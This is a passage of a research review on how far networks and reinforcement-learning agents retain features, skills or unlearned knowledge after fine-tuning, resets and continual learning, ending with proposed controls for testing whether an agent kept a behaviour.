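The comparison is less reliable at higher levels of performance. AlexNet's ratio for 90 per cent recovery was 0.5 whichever layer was reset. Retraining first cut the learning rate after 30,000 batches, compared with 60,000 in the original training, so the ratio probably reflects the schedule more than anything the network kept.

### Fine-tuning changes the features it tests

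A test on a frozen encoder leaves the encoder unchanged. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) analysed what happens to good features when the whole network is trained, starting from a new head. They used a two-layer linear network with output vᵀBx, where B turns the input x into features and v is the head. Gradient descent changes B only along directions in which the training inputs lie, so features for other kinds of input stay the same, but all inputs share the head.

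Suppose the input x consists of two numbers, B adds them to make a single feature, and the right output is twice the sum. In the training data, the second number is always zero. If B is frozen, the head learns the weight v = 2, which is right for every input. If both layers train in very small steps, starting from v = 0, the head's weight stops at about 1.25 and B's weight on the first number grows from 1 to about 1.60. The training error is then zero, because 1.25 × 1.60 = 2. But B's weight on the second number is still 1, so B no longer computes the sum, and the network outputs 1.25 instead of 2 for the input (0, 1).

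Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion. In the example, if the head started at v = 2, there would be no error for B to correct. They therefore recommend fitting the head on frozen features before fine-tuning the whole network. They compared the methods on Living-17, a set of photographs of 17 categories of animal in which the test includes kinds of each animal that were absent from training. For example, a network trained on black bears and sloth bears has to recognise polar bears as bears.

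| What they trained | Accuracy on familiar kinds | Accuracy on new kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Linear head only | 96.5% | 82.2% |
| Whole network | 97.1% | 77.8% |
| Linear head, then whole network | 97.8% | 82.6% |

Over ten such tests, fine-tuning the whole network scored about two points higher than a linear head on familiar data but seven points lower on new data. The changes in the features fit the theory. Fine-tuning on Living-17 moved the features of familiar kinds of image by an average of 0.0188 and those of new kinds by 0.0167, while fitting the head first reduced both movements to about 0.001. The linear head's advantage depends on good initial features, and fine-tuning did better on new images that closely resembled the training ones.

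After an agent is fine-tuned, a high score on the retraining levels partly measures features that did not exist before retraining. A low score on other levels doesn't show that the old features were poor, since fine-tuning may have distorted them. Fitting the head before unfreezing the encoder only partly solves this, because researchers usually turn to fine-tuning when no head has worked. But they can run readout tests before they unfreeze anything, and keep a copy of the original encoder.

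### Agents that recover from a reset

Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) found in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that agents overfit their earliest experience and then fail to learn from later experience. In an extreme case, an agent that made 100,000 updates on its first 100 moves never recovered, even after nearly a million more. To remedy this, they periodically reset an agent's last layers and let it continue learning.

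Resetting the last of five layers in an agent called SPR every 20,000 steps raised its typical score on 26 Atari games from 0.38 to 0.48, where 0 is random play and 1 is human play. Resetting the last three of seven layers in DrQ, an agent that controls simulated robots from images, raised its score from 569 to 762. The agents' scores dropped after each reset and then recovered quickly. This suggests that the remaining layers held most of what the agent had learned, and that a new head could soon learn to use it.

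But the agents also kept their replay buffers. When Nikishin and colleagues emptied DrQ's buffer at each reset, the agent had to learn almost from scratch, although its lower layers were intact. A third agent, SAC, recovered even when they reset every layer. In one task it returned to its old level within a few thousand steps. Since it had no trained weights left, its knowledge of the task can only have come from the buffer. Recovery that takes few steps can also involve a lot of training. SAC made 32 updates per step, so 3,000 steps would have included 96,000 updates.

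The Atari agent gives better evidence about layers. Resetting its last layer helped, but resetting the whole network clearly hurt. Both resets kept the replay buffer, so the lower layers held something the agent couldn't quickly relearn from its stored experience. Nikishin and colleagues think good features are harder to learn in Atari than in the robot tasks, especially when the robot agent receives joint positions instead of images.

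### Forgotten tasks that a new head can still read

Networks that learn several tasks in turn usually get worse at the earlier ones. Researchers have used readout tests to check whether the network has lost what it learned about an earlier task or only the ability to turn it into correct answers. *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* (2022) measures this by fitting the best linear head for the old task before and after the network learns a new one, then subtracting the second head's accuracy from the first's.

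By this measure, networks often forget less than their outputs suggest. According to *Preserving Linear Separability in Continual Learning by Backward Feature Projection* (2023), some researchers had concluded from such results that forgetting happens mainly in the last layer. In an experiment with artificial features in *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026), accuracy on an old task fell by 0.26, but the accuracy of refitted linear heads fell by only 0.12. In another condition, the refitted heads lost almost no accuracy. The old head made errors there because the features had grown larger since it was fitted.

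*Lost or Hidden?* (2026) describes a more restricted repair. The researchers looked for a linear map that turns the network's new features back into its old ones, then applied the heads for the old task. This restored most of the lost accuracy, but only one of the training methods they tried allowed a full recovery. Part of the forgetting was therefore a change in the format of the features, and part was probably real loss.

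These comparisons leave out how well a linear head would have done before the network learned the task. Suppose a head scores 60 per cent before the network learns the task, 85 per cent just after, and 62 per cent after several more tasks. Only two of the 25 points gained by learning the task remain, even though the final score is far above a chance level of 10 per cent. *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025) repeats an experiment by Hess and colleagues that tracked the accuracy of linear heads for one task through a sequence of image tasks. Their accuracy quickly fell to its level from before the network had trained on that task. The heads could still perform the task, but mostly by using general features that the network had not learned from it.

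*Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse* (2026) cites a similar warning by van de Ven and colleagues that a head can succeed even if the network retains no knowledge of the task. The paper responds by adding other tests, including one that resets and retrains the classifier. But the same objection applies to a retrained classifier unless the researcher also trains one on a network that never learned the task.

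### Skills that come back within a few steps

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to count how often a given letter, nearly always *a*, occurs in a string. They then fine-tuned them to count *b*, using strings in which *b* always occurred exactly once more than *a*. A network can solve this task by counting *a* as before and adding one. They call such a small addition to an old skill a wrapper.

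Several tests supported the idea that the network kept its ability to count a's after fine-tuning. When the fine-tuning used a small learning rate, linear heads could still read the number of a's from the network's activations. Removing just 5 to 15 neurons made the network better at counting a's and worse at the new task. When the network was trained to count a's again, it reached perfect accuracy after about 3,000 updates.

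The control, a network that had originally learned to count b's, needed 4,500 updates to learn to count a's, and succeeded only with the larger of two learning rates. The original skill thus saved about a third of the updates. Most of the speed came from what any network trained to count letters would have. The saving was larger for networks that had practised counting both letters before fine-tuning, which recovered in 100 to 1,000 updates.

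Jain and colleagues ran a similar test on language models that write children's stories. They fine-tuned the models, in several ways, to stop writing stories with a plot twist, and then to write them again. The control model had not been trained on any stories with a twist. Some of the fine-tuned models still put twists in 44 to 69 per cent of their stories before the second round of training, which gave them a head start. The fairest comparison is between the control and the two fine-tuned models that also started at 12 per cent.

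| Model | Twists at the start | After 30 updates | After 300 | After 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, first setting | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Fine-tuned, second setting | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| Never saw a twist | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The models that had once written twists relearned faster, but the control had caught up by 3,000 updates. Almost all the percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, so each may come from only about 16 stories, and the gap between 44 and 31 per cent could be two stories. The training loss is stronger evidence, because in the models that had once written twists it fell within 30 to 300 updates to a level that the control never reached.

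### Relearning after unlearning

Unlearning methods train a network to lose particular knowledge, such as a category of image or a set of facts, and fast relearning is a common sign that they have failed. Recent work suggests that what a network retains depends on how long it was fine-tuned. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on an artificial language in which every symbol could be written in six equivalent ways, then fine-tuned the models on text that used only three of the six.

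The networks soon produced almost none of the three deleted forms, which had made up half of their output. But they still processed these forms in the input much as they did permitted ones with the same meaning. Replacing a permitted form with its deleted equivalent hardly changed the activations used to predict the next symbol. The networks began to treat deleted forms as if they meant something else only after orders of magnitude more fine-tuning.

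Luo and colleagues trace the slow loss to noise that builds up over many updates. The time it takes is proportional to 1/η², where η is the learning rate, while the time until the network stops producing the deleted forms is proportional to 1/η. Halving the learning rate therefore quadruples the time for the slow loss but only doubles the time until the network stops producing the deleted forms. The researchers found a similar gap between the two kinds of forgetting in a model trained on two languages and fine-tuned on one.

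A relearning test run soon after unlearning may therefore detect representations that much more fine-tuning would remove. The test also needs a suitable baseline, and random weights are a lenient one because they lack everything else the network learned. For image classifiers, *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) uses a better baseline, a network retrained from scratch without the category to be forgotten. Several unlearning methods reduced accuracy on that category to zero, yet linear heads could still recognise it well from the unlearned networks' features. The paper uses these heads only to check its other measures of how far an unlearned network differs from the retrained one.

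Recovery also depends on the retraining data. According to *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), forgotten information returned most strongly when the new training text shared its sentence structure with the forgotten text. About 24 updates on such text restored the information almost completely. Text in the style of the test questions had a much weaker effect. A failure to recover may therefore mean only that the researcher chose the wrong data. Recovery is most informative when the retraining data don't contain the forgotten answers, because the network can't have relearned them from those data.

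The best-controlled experiment comes from speech recognition. In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) modelled children adopted abroad, who lose their first language but may relearn its sounds unusually fast. They trained networks on one language, such as German, then switched them completely to another, such as French. After 4,000 updates in French, a network's accuracy on German was 25.9 per cent, about the same as the 25.4 per cent it would get by ignoring the sound and guessing from the preceding text.

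When retrained on their first language, the networks learned it 14 per cent faster than networks that had never been trained on it. They also did better than networks first trained on a related language, a control that matters because German and English share many sounds. Networks trained on English and then French also identified German sounds better than networks trained only on French, even though they had had no training on German.

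The early layers were responsible for the relearning advantage. The networks' activations still resembled those of German-trained networks in the first four of the encoder's 12 layers, but hardly at all in the other eight. When Plantinga and colleagues replaced the earliest layers with those of a network without the early training, the advantage disappeared.

A comparison with training from scratch can be misleading. After their start in German, the same networks reached 80 per cent accuracy in French with 30 per cent fewer updates than networks that started with French. They had never heard French, so they can't have kept any of it. The saving came entirely from features useful for both languages.

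### Agents that lose a skill before they need it

In supervised fine-tuning, an old skill may survive for a long time because the training data barely affect it, but an agent that learns from reward can lose one much sooner. *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* divides a game into states near the start and far states, which the agent reaches only after mastering the near ones. While the agent practises on the near states, every update also changes its behaviour in the far ones, and it gets no training there to correct the damage.

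In one experiment, a simulated robot arm had to hammer in a nail, push an object, pull out a peg and push an object around a wall, in that order. The agent had already learned the last two tasks. When the researchers fine-tuned it on the whole sequence, its success rate on those two collapsed before it had learned to get that far, and it then relearned them slowly. They measured how much the earlier training helped with the formula

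(A − B) ÷ (1 − B)

where A is the average success rate during fine-tuning and B is the average for an agent trained from scratch. The value is 0 if the earlier training made no difference and 1 if the agent succeeded throughout. For the two known tasks it was 0.15 and 0.17, with so much variation between runs that the true value could be zero. When four new tasks came first instead of two, it was 0.03 and zero. The agent had plainly possessed both skills, and a researcher who judged only by the speed of recovery would have concluded that it hadn't.

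The researchers prevented the loss by adding a penalty for departing from the original agent's choices in 10,000 recorded situations, which raised the values for the original sequence to 0.95 and 0.97. Plain fine-tuning worked just as well as fine-tuning with the penalty when the known tasks came at the start of the sequence, so the loss came from the delay before the agent practised its old skills again.

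The result was more extreme in NetHack, a long and difficult dungeon game. An agent that had learned by imitating an expert program scored over 5,000 points but rarely left the first level. After plain fine-tuning it scored only 647, while an agent trained from scratch scored 776. When fine-tuning included a penalty that kept the agent's choices close to those of the original, it scored 10,588.

The robot regained its skills but performed them differently than before. The researchers recorded the original agent's actions and calculated the probability the fine-tuned agent assigned to them. These probabilities fell sharply during fine-tuning and did not return to their original values when the success rate did. As the agent relearned, activations in the policy network's early layers became more like the original ones, but those in the later layers did not. An agent can therefore recover its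 score with a partly new solution, which may lead it to pursue a different goal outside the retraining levels.

The researchers also reset the last layer of the agent's policy and value networks before fine-tuning. All the methods then did worse, but the protected agents still learned faster than one trained from scratch. The earlier training had apparently left something useful in both the features and the layer that turned them into actions.

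### Controls that make recovery informative

A researcher testing whether an agent has kept a behaviour needs to compare it with a matched agent that never had it. Suppose agent A learns to reach scattered coins in CoinRun, then trains on levels that reward only reaching the end, until it runs past every coin. Agent B has the same architecture and plays the same levels for the same total number of steps, but is only ever rewarded for reaching the end. The researcher then retrains both agents to reach scattered coins. In the invented figures below, an agent trained from scratch needs 50 million steps to learn this.

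| Outcome | Agent A | Agent B | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 million | 12 million | Nearly all of A's saving comes from general skill at the game. |
| Second | 10 million | 40 million | A kept something specific to reaching coins. |

A's completion ratio is 10/50 = 0.2 in both cases, so the ratio alone can't distinguish them. The comparison needs several agents of each kind, since the random seed could easily cause a difference of two million steps.

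The agent that Langosco and colleagues trained never learned to reach scattered coins, so the question is whether its encoder represents them, not whether it kept an old behaviour. The matched agent for comparison would be trained on levels without coins.

Both agents must have equal data and training: the same retraining levels, learning-rate schedule, number of updates per step and starting weights for the new heads. If they have replay buffers, the researcher should empty both or fill both with the same experience. Otherwise A could relearn from its own recordings of successful play, as SAC did. The researcher should also record the whole learning curve, because the control may catch up, as it did with the plot twists.

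It would help to also retrain both agents on levels that don't teach the behaviour, such as ordinary ones where the coin is next to the end wall. If A starts going to scattered coins again and B doesn't, the retraining data can't explain the difference.

The third control is to measure how much fine-tuning changes each layer's weights and, on a fixed set of recorded frames, its activations. Both measurements are necessary because small changes in weights can add up to large changes in activations deeper in the network. If A recovers while its encoder barely changes, but B recovers only after its encoder changes a lot, A's encoder had probably kept what the behaviour needs. If both encoders change a lot, and by similar amounts, fine-tuning may have rebuilt this in both.

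Distance alone can still mislead, because in the two-row game changing two weights was enough to create a new comparison. The researcher can therefore repeat the retraining with the encoder frozen at its starting weights, or replace A's early layers with B's, as in the speech experiment. If A then loses its advantage, those layers were probably responsible for it. But a swap can also slow relearning by breaking the co-adaptation between layers. To check for this, the researcher can swap in early layers from another agent with the same training history as A. If that agent's layers preserve the advantage and B's don't, broken co-adaptation can't be the whole explanation.
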